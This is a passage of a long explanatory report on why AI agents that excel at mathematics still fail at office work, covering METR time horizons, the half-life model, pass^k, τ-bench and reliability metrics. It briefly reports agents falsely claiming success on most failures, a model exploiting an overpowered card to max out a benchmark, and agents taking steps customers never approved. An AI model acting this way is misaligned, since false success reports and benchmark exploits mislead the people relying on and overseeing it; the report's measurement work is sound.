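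One could extend the paradox to social abilities, which are also old and might be needed to know that a manager would want to hear about a discrepancy before approving a payment. But then any remaining weakness of machines could be attributed to evolution after the fact. The order of progress is also a problem for the theory. Machines learned to recognise objects in photographs by the mid-2010s, years before they could prove research-level theorems, although sight is by far the older ability. The millions of labelled photographs that developers had for training seem to have mattered more than how long sight took to evolve.

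### Common sense

Another familiar explanation is that models lack common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that nobody bothers to state. Researchers have tested this with short questions, a classic one being what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Another test, HellaSwag, asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. When it came out in 2019, people scored above 95% and the best models below 48%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in 2023.

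The explanation that AI systems lack common sense in general no longer fits results like these, or Astra's near-perfect score in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, whose games require hardly any specialist knowledge.

The newest models still make simple errors during longer work. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra got many blank results and reported them as a finding. Most people would first suspect that something had broken. Astra could very probably have explained the problem if someone had asked it why a model might return nothing.

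The wording of a common-sense test question directs the model to the relevant fact, but in a job of several hundred steps, the agent has to notice for itself that one fact among thousands is odd. This fits Ethan Mollick's trials of Fable, which fixed the faults in its literature course within minutes once he pointed them out.

The phrase "lack of common sense" describes this failure but doesn't explain much about its cause. An agent could miss an odd detail because its training never rewarded noticing such things, or because its history was so long that the detail got lost. The label is useful mainly for warning employers that a model that answers every question about a job correctly may still do the job badly.

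### Learning from practice

A clerk who files an expense claim badly on Monday will do it better by Friday. A released model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent can learn from Monday's claim only if the harness keeps notes or a record of the work. If agents use these records poorly, they will remain beginners at every workplace, however many claims they file.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July to measure this. In the benchmark, EBR-bench, agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of text on cards, so weak vision shouldn't matter much. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can achieve up to 21 objectives. The agents had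 the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. Much of the trouble came from "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck. When the deck runs out, the day ends, so careless play leaves less time for objectives:

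| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | about 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The agents also kept returning to a few of the 32 combinations of background, specialty and deck role that players can choose. A detailed strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Epoch concluded that models remained fairly limited by what their training had covered.

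That result is now out of date. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch banned it because it let players avoid most of the difficulties the test was meant to measure. Even so, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that frontier models score better on average than the median person and occasionally match the best. The human scores come from 13 people with varying experience of the game, who each played for up to 60 hours.

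A high score could come from a better start instead of from learning, so Epoch also gives agents only two playthroughs and compares the results:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs without practice.

In July these scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. The newest analysis, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

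The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch measures a person's learning by comparing their first two playthroughs with their last two, and the first two didn't count towards their score. People may have tried less hard in those, which would exaggerate their improvement, though the records of their games show no sign that they did.

Office work is harder to learn from than the game, whose rules don't change and whose objectives are definite. A finance department might return a claim three weeks later with a one-line comment. When Generality Labs, an independent auditor, examined EBR-bench in July, it found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. An agent that kept such notes on purchasing rules would have last month's budget alongside this month's. Epoch declined to make agents tidy their notes because it considers keeping useful notes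 part of the ability it is measuring.

Weak learning can't explain the failures in OSWorld 2.0 or AutomationBench, because agents there do each job once and have no earlier attempts to learn from. It would explain why an agent that starts out like a promising new employee might be no better by its tenth week. That description fit July's models well, but whether it fits the newest ones is doubtful.

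### How far the puzzle rests on an unfair comparison

An expense claim of 493 steps is neither short nor well defined, even though the work is routine. METR thought in 2025 that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. On that view, an agent that can easily add up a hotel bill may still fail at the claim because it has to get several hundred easy steps right in a row.

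People make mistakes on expense claims too. In OS-Marathon, they got 80.5% of items, such as receipts, completely right. If their errors were independent, a person would process ten receipts without a mistake only about 11% of the time (0.805¹⁰). Most people would therefore score very badly if each claim were graded only as pass or fail. Offices cope because a colleague sends the form back and the claimant corrects it.

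Selective reporting also makes the gap between mathematics and office work look wider than it is. Companies announce the open problems their models solve and say little about those they don't, whereas an office benchmark averages over every task. But selection can't explain Astra's score of about 98% on FrontierMath, which is also an average.

The comparison is therefore partly unfair, but a real difference remains after correcting for that. In OS-Marathon, people and agents worked under the same conditions, and the agent's score fell far more than the human score on tasks that involved more applications. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, since nearly half the shortest workflows in OSWorld 2.0 were hard for agents.

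METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) looked at underspecified work separately by comparing tasks on how "messy" they were, meaning how closely they resembled real work in ways such as unclear feedback. No model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison is useful because it covered only software and research tasks, where the models were strongest.

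### Depth of reasoning against ease of checking

The table sets out five kinds of work from the tests so far. The placements in the middle columns are rough.

| Work | Depth of reasoning | Missing context | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | High | None | Some: the agent can test its own calculations | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Moderate | High | Strong: the game responds to every move | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings) |
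| Simple Zapier workflows | Low | None | Some: the agent can compare its work with explicit instructions | 97% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| AutomationBench | Low | High | Weak: a wrong record looks much like a right one | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figure) |
| Designing evaluations for METR | High | Moderate | Weak: researchers judge the finished design | None useful; newest models "borderline" |

Depth of reasoning predicts these results poorly. The two tasks that need the deepest reasoning are at opposite ends of the range, and so are the two that need the shallowest, excluding the evaluation designs, which have no percentage. Ease of checking is a better predictor if it counts only checks the agent can use, in training or during the work. Zapier can easily check work on AutomationBench because it has the answer key, but an agent that never sees the key can't.

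Missing context has the best direct evidence of any single cause, because Haiku's fall from 97% to 1.5% happened with one model on the same kind of work. Yet Astra learned the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games almost perfectly. In those games, unlike in a customer database, a wrong guess about the rules soon leads to a move that doesn't work. Missing facts seem to do the most damage when the agent gets no sign that it has missed them.

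Nobody outside the AI companies can yet tell whether agents fail at expense claims because they have had too little practice or because they get so little feedback on their mistakes. Five examples are too few to settle this, particularly when developers train most heavily on work that is easy to check. Only developers can give agents more practice, but an employer can make its portal reject a claim when the total doesn't match the receipts.

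## How does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

An agent that almost never gets a single step wrong can still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *s*, and the agent never repairs an error. The whole task then succeeds with probability

*P* = *sⁿ*.

The recorded expense claim took 493 steps. Even on a shorter task of 318 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would succeed only about 4% of the time (0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.041). Turning the formula round, *s* = *P*^(1/*n*), gives the accuracy each step needs for a chosen overall success rate:

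| Success on all 318 steps | Success needed on each step | Errors this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 99% | 1 in 100 steps |
| 50% | 99.78% | about 1 in 460 |
| 80% | 99.93% | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 99% | 99.997% | about 1 in 32,000 |

The differences in the middle column are so small that a test of 100 single steps would hardly separate an agent that nearly always fails the whole task from one that nearly always finishes it. The agent in the top row would make one mistake on average, and the others would usually make none.

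In this model, any error makes the whole task fail, but agents can notice and fix some of their errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an unfixed error, and it completes the 318-step task 73% of the time instead of 4%. If it fixes half of its errors, it completes the task 20% of the time.

Steps are also an awkward unit of length, because one agent may write a short program that does the work of another agent's fifty clicks. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it.

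### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took. If METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate, usually an expert's. The agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

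A logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones, summarises the results. For a task of length *t*, it predicts a success rate of

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

The fitting procedure chooses *h* and β separately for each agent. When *t* = *h* the formula gives exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls, and the 80% horizon depends on both:

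80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 but only about 70 minutes when β is 0.6. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how long a task they can complete reliably.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's daily work. METR's human testers came to each task with little or no background, like a new recruit or a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. Most of the tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

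METR also requires that a long task can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, entering 200 unrelated receipts is a short task done 200 times.

### The newest results

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. The article relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. Newsroom America notes that the update added much longer tasks than the earlier set contained, as well as more open-ended ones.

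The new doubling time, about 110 days, is in line with earlier estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with a 95% interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. The working week fits the trend too. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours. Seven months of growth at the new rate would bring that to

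12 × 2^(7/3.6) ≈ 46 hours

by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set of tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its confidence interval was so wide.

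*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), looks at errors in the human task times. Changing how the analysis handled them moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. METR's figures are therefore more reliable for judging how fast agents are improving than for judging whether an agent can handle a 30-hour job today.

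Some doublings of the time horizon also take more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a model could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

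### The half-life model

METR's curve describes how success falls but doesn't explain why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes an explanation based on the hazard rate, the risk of failing in the next moment for an agent that hasn't failed yet. If this risk is the same for every minute of human working time, success falls in the way a radioactive substance decays:

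*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the agent's half-life and equals its 50% horizon. This is the formula *sⁿ* again, with minutes of human time in place of steps. It explains why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't simply do it twice to finish a two-day job. The agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work but only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

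The half-life also fixes every other horizon. For a success rate *p*, the horizon is

*T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon should therefore be about one-third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about one-seventh, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, should shorten the horizon by another factor of ten.

This prediction is easy to test because METR publishes 80% horizons. The GPT-5 figures below come from METR's report on that model, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

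| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | 80% horizon from METR's curve | METR's 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 h | 3 h 50 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10% |

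Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, fits the prediction within the margin of error. GPT-5 fits less well. For Opus 4.6, the prediction is more than three times too long, even after METR corrected its estimate. Anyone who used the half-life to choose jobs with an 80% chance of success would have given the model jobs that were much too long.

### Why the prediction fails for newer models

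Part of the mismatch comes from the shape of METR's curve. METR points out in a research note that a logistic curve predicts a strong agent will almost never fail a very easy task, but real agents occasionally do. If an agent succeeds on only 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the fit worsens so much that a flatter curve fits better overall. The flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models and lowers their 80% horizon.

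The note measures this effect by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change improves the model's record, its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rises from about a tenth to over a fifth, much closer to Ord's one-third. The earlier estimate of 14.5 hours was too high for a related reason. A software mistake had flattened all the curves.

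Errors in the times recorded for humans also lower the 80% horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If a two-hour task is listed as taking 40 minutes, an agent that fails it seems to have failed a 40-minute task.

But even perfect timings and a better curve might not restore the one-third ratio, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord raises in a footnote. Suppose every task follows the half-life model exactly, but for some agent half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 50 hours. Over the whole set, the 50% horizon is about 4 hours 10 minutes and the 80% horizon is 43 minutes, about one-sixth of that. The harder tasks quickly bring the overall success rate below 80%, while the easier ones keep it above 50% for hours.

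In METR's tests, GPT-5's chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). Nguyen and Fithian compared repeated runs of the same task across 26 AI systems and also found that the runs tended to end the same way.

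A 50% horizon is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether an agent will complete a particular job. The agent may nearly always complete a given two-hour job or never complete it, and someone assigning the work can't tell which from the job's length.

### Whether the risk changes during a task

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can look much like an agent whose risk of failure falls as it works. The results of METR's human testers are ambiguous in a similar way. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant risk would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but adds that combining people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

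Ord no longer thinks AI agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's newer view that their hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", but proves that a horizon curve can't establish this. Whenever a logistic curve puts the 80% horizon below a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it does for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the risk of failure within each task could be falling, constant or rising, because the right differences between tasks would produce the same curve in all three cases.

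Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. Zhao uses them and finds no evidence in METR's data that the risk of failure falls during a task. The analysis relies on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when their own earlier errors were in the context, and using larger models didn't fix this. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect and could execute much longer tasks.

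Zhao's experiments used models that do reason before answering, and lengthening the task still hurt them. Each problem was a chain of arithmetic. The model started with a digit, multiplied it by one number from a list, added another, and used the result for the next step. The first 24 steps of each 48-step chain were identical to a separate 24-step chain. In a pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length:

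| Length of the chain | Runs with the first 24 steps correct |
|---|---|
| 24 steps | 697 of 800 (87%) |
| 48 steps | 573 of 800 (72%) |

If steps were independent, these two rates would differ only by chance. In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. Zhao also compared chains of 48 and 96 steps on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and found a drop of 31.5 percentage points on the steps that both chains shared. The longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

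The risk of error wasn't constant within the long chains either. If it had been, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen's success rate in the pilot was about 50 percentage points lower than that. Its errors became more common later in the chain, whereas Ord described a risk that declined.

Asking for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, brought the error rate back down to that of a short chain. The experiment can't show whether the shorter list or the fresh start reduced the errors. An office could divide a long job in the same way, but somebody would have to check the result of each part before the agent began the next, or an early mistake would carry over.

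These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current agents. Agents in ChainWorld also did worse on individual computer tasks when they received several at once. Because of such drops, multiplying an agent's success rates on short tasks could overestimate its chance of finishing a long one. If the agent repairs its mistakes well, that would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

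### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

Many employers would want to know how long a task can be if the agent must succeed 99 times in 100. METR says that measuring this would take many more tasks, all very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If mistakes in the instructions or the scoring program make 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent can reach 99% at any length.

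Calculating the figure from the existing curves doesn't work, because it depends almost entirely on which curve one chooses. For Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

- the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes
- METR's logistic curve, extended to 99%, gives about 20 seconds

The logistic figure is hard to trust because the curve fits worst on very short tasks. But the failures that flatten the curve were real, so the 10-minute estimate may well be too high.

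The trends in the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace. On the half-life model, the 99% horizon must double about six times to reach the current 50% horizon. That would take nearly four years at the seven-month doubling time that Ord used, or about 22 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. At the faster rate, if a model can do a week's work half the time in late 2026, a successor could do it 99% of the time in late 2028. The wait would be longer if the true curve is as flat as METR's recent fits.

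### How far software results carry over to office work

METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even on software, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole, as an employer would, instead of relying on an automatic test.

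In some fields, the time a task takes people may be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little correlation with AI success on video-understanding tasks. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If length barely predicts success, an agent still has an average success rate, but a horizon in hours hardly helps an employer choose which jobs to hand over.

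AI agents can struggle with much shorter tasks in general computer work than in software. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% of the workflows that should take a person under 45 minutes. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, meaning it was predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long.

Figures from inside the AI companies show the same pattern, even for technical work. Naam estimates that the best models in September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times Google's, which puts the 80% horizon at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Naam converted it from Epoch AI's capability index, and if it is too high, the ratios are too.

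Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible for an agent, for instance because it lacks access to a system. A few such tasks can shorten its 80% horizon a lot. Suppose an agent follows the half-life model on most of its work but always fails 15% of tasks, whatever their length. Its 50% horizon falls by less than a quarter, while its 80% horizon falls by almost three-quarters. If it always fails more than 20% of tasks, it has no 80% horizon at all. Giving that agent the missing access might help it reach 80%, but breaking the work into shorter tasks wouldn't.

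## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

Suppose two agents are tested every month on the same 100 expense claims, and each gets 80 right every time. The steady agent always fails the same 20, which are all in a foreign currency. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every claim, so it fails different ones each month.

The two agents are equally accurate, but the steady one is much easier to deploy because the finance department can send foreign claims to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent's mistakes follow no pattern, so somebody has to check all 100 claims to find the 20 mistakes. The steady agent's failures also probably share a cause that a developer could fix, such as a missing table of exchange rates.

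Repeating a task can correct random failures. If the erratic agent works out a claim five times and the office takes the majority answer, the result is right about 94% of the time, provided the attempts are independent. Repetition wouldn't help the steady agent with foreign claims. Voting also only works for answers that can wait, such as a total on a form, not for actions such as issuing a refund.

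### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures with confusingly similar names capture this difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

The table gives both for the two agents over eight attempts, averaged over all 100 claims:

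| | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic agent | 80% | 99.9997% | 16.8% |

Pass@k suits a search for a proof that a program can check, while pass^k suits customer service, where the agent gets only one attempt with each customer and every customer expects it to work.

An agent with an average accuracy of 80% can have a pass^8 anywhere from about 17% to 80%, depending on how concentrated its failures are in particular tasks. Testers therefore can't calculate pass^k from average accuracy and have to run each task several times. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and *k* = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 60%.

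### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and a simulated customer-service test. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a shop's or airline's database. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants through conversation.

In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The agent should tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, then return the bottle. A program checks that the database ends up in the one correct state and that the agent's messages contain both figures.

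The simulated customer words things differently each time, so repeated runs test whether an agent can handle the same request in different conversations. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight runs, was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o could do some of the tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

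An agent can break the policy and still pass. Yao and colleagues note that it could, for example, return an item without getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

### Current results on τ-bench and its successors

Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind τ-bench, extended the test with τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. The extensions include spoken conversations, a banking help desk, and telephone support in which the customer also has tools to operate.

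Current models do well on the older parts of the benchmark. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran a corrected Japanese version, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 90.7% on airline tasks, 84.5% on shop tasks and 99.4% on telephone support. These are averages over three runs, so they don't show how often all three runs of a task succeeded.

The banking tasks are much harder. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's products and procedures, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them. Sierra reports repeated runs for two leading models. The last column is calculated by dividing pass^4 by pass^1:

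| Model | pass^1 | pass^4 | Chance that three more attempts succeed after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, best at launch in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, best some months later | 37.4% | 20.6% | 55% |

On these tasks, if GPT-5.5 succeeded once, the chance that its next three attempts would all succeed was therefore only slightly above 50%. That is a clear improvement on GPT-5.2, though some of it may come from a higher reasoning setting and different search tools.

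Scores have risen further since. Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis doesn't report pass^k, so it is unclear whether these models are also more consistent.

Faulty tasks can make an agent look erratic. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the original airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so whether the agent passed depended on a guess.

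A flaw in the scoring software also hid unreliability. When a model returned an empty or malformed response, the software tried again, and if the problem persisted, it excluded the run. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended half its airline runs with an empty response but scored 93.3%. Counting those runs as failures reduced its score to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to the strongest models' scores.

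### How Princeton measured reliability

Pass^k measures only whether results repeat. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a fuller profile, of the kind that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton researchers divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | How the researchers measure it |
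|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Run each task five times and see how often the results agree |
| | Types of action | Compare how often each type of action occurs in different runs |
| | Order of actions | Compare the sequences of actions |
| | Resources | Compare the cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Make tools fail with 20% probability and see how much accuracy falls |
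| | Environment | Do the same after changing date formats, field names and so on |
| | Wording | Do the same after paraphrasing the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its success rate |
| | Discrimination | See how often a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| | Brier score | Subtract the average squared gap between confidence and result from 1 |
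| Safety | Compliance | Count the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | Grade how serious the violations are |

For an agent with success rate *p* on a task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.6² = 0.36. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

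The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. The researchers leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a high score.

The study tests 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One is a set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks, chosen because an earlier audit found errors in the other 24. The other is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly.

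### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions may make it easier for agents to behave consistently, whereas an agent searching the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows a noticeable jump in accuracy for the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

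Larger models were often less consistent than small ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. That may not matter if the result is right, but it makes their work harder to audit.

Most agents handled timeouts and server errors well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. Rewording was a bigger problem on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

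The most recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone considering automating expense claims.

### Knowing when it is likely to be wrong

Predictability matters most for unsupervised work, because an agent that recognises when it is likely to fail can stop and ask. Suppose the erratic agent passes the 20 claims it is least confident about to a clerk. If its confidence perfectly separates the claims it gets right from those it gets wrong, the other 80 are all correct. If its confidence is unrelated to success, about 16 of the other 80 are still wrong, and the clerk has prevented about four mistakes by processing 20 claims.

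An agent that reports 80% confidence on every claim is perfectly calibrated if it gets 80% of them right, but its ratings don't show which claims to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. A score of 1 means every success gets a higher rating than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was particularly well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently rated its confidence too low. On τ-bench, every model was severely overconfident, and the newer Claude models were only modestly better.

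Discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, has improved less. On GAIA, most models were somewhat more accurate on the answers they rated most confident, but this ability has stagnated, and some of the newest models are worse at it. On τ-bench it has generally improved, though from a very low level. For most models, setting aside the least confident runs left the remaining runs no more accurate than setting aside runs at random. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did a little better.

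The most accurate of the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard succeeds 80.0% of the time, but its discrimination score, which measures how well an agent distinguishes its successes from its failures, is only 0.54. The highest discrimination score on the leaderboard is 0.75. An employer who chose the most accurate agent would therefore get one that can hardly tell when it has failed.

The ratings also come too late to prevent mistakes, because an agent gives them only after it has issued the refund or changed the booking. A low rating could help a reviewer decide what to check, but an agent working alone needs to recognize that it might be wrong before it acts, and the study doesn't test whether agents do this.

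### Asking first and reporting failure

Office benchmarks seldom allow or require agents to ask questions, so they provide little evidence on whether agents ask when they should. There is some evidence in Sierra's review of thousands of banking runs, where many models did what the customer wanted and then took steps the customer hadn't approved, such as filing a fraud dispute when replacing a card. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at stopping before it took such steps.

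There is more evidence on false reports of success, and it is bad. Take Opus 4.7's April figures on AutomationBench, a 9.9% completion rate and false claims of success on 72% of failures. Assuming that it also declared success whenever it did succeed, the share of its success reports that were true was

0.099 / (0.099 + 0.72 × 0.901) ≈ 13%.

An agent doing easier work would have fewer failures to misreport. If it completed 80% of its tasks and still declared success on 72% of its failures, about 85% of its success reports would be true. That is only slightly above the 80% you would expect from its accuracy alone, so a success report would add very little information. Checking the outcome directly, for instance by looking up the refund in the database, is much more useful.

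Agents also tend to stop too early on OSWorld 2.0, which supports the same conclusion. Newer models complete far more of the tasks in both benchmarks, but that doesn't show whether they report their remaining failures more accurately.

### How much weight the reliability scores can bear

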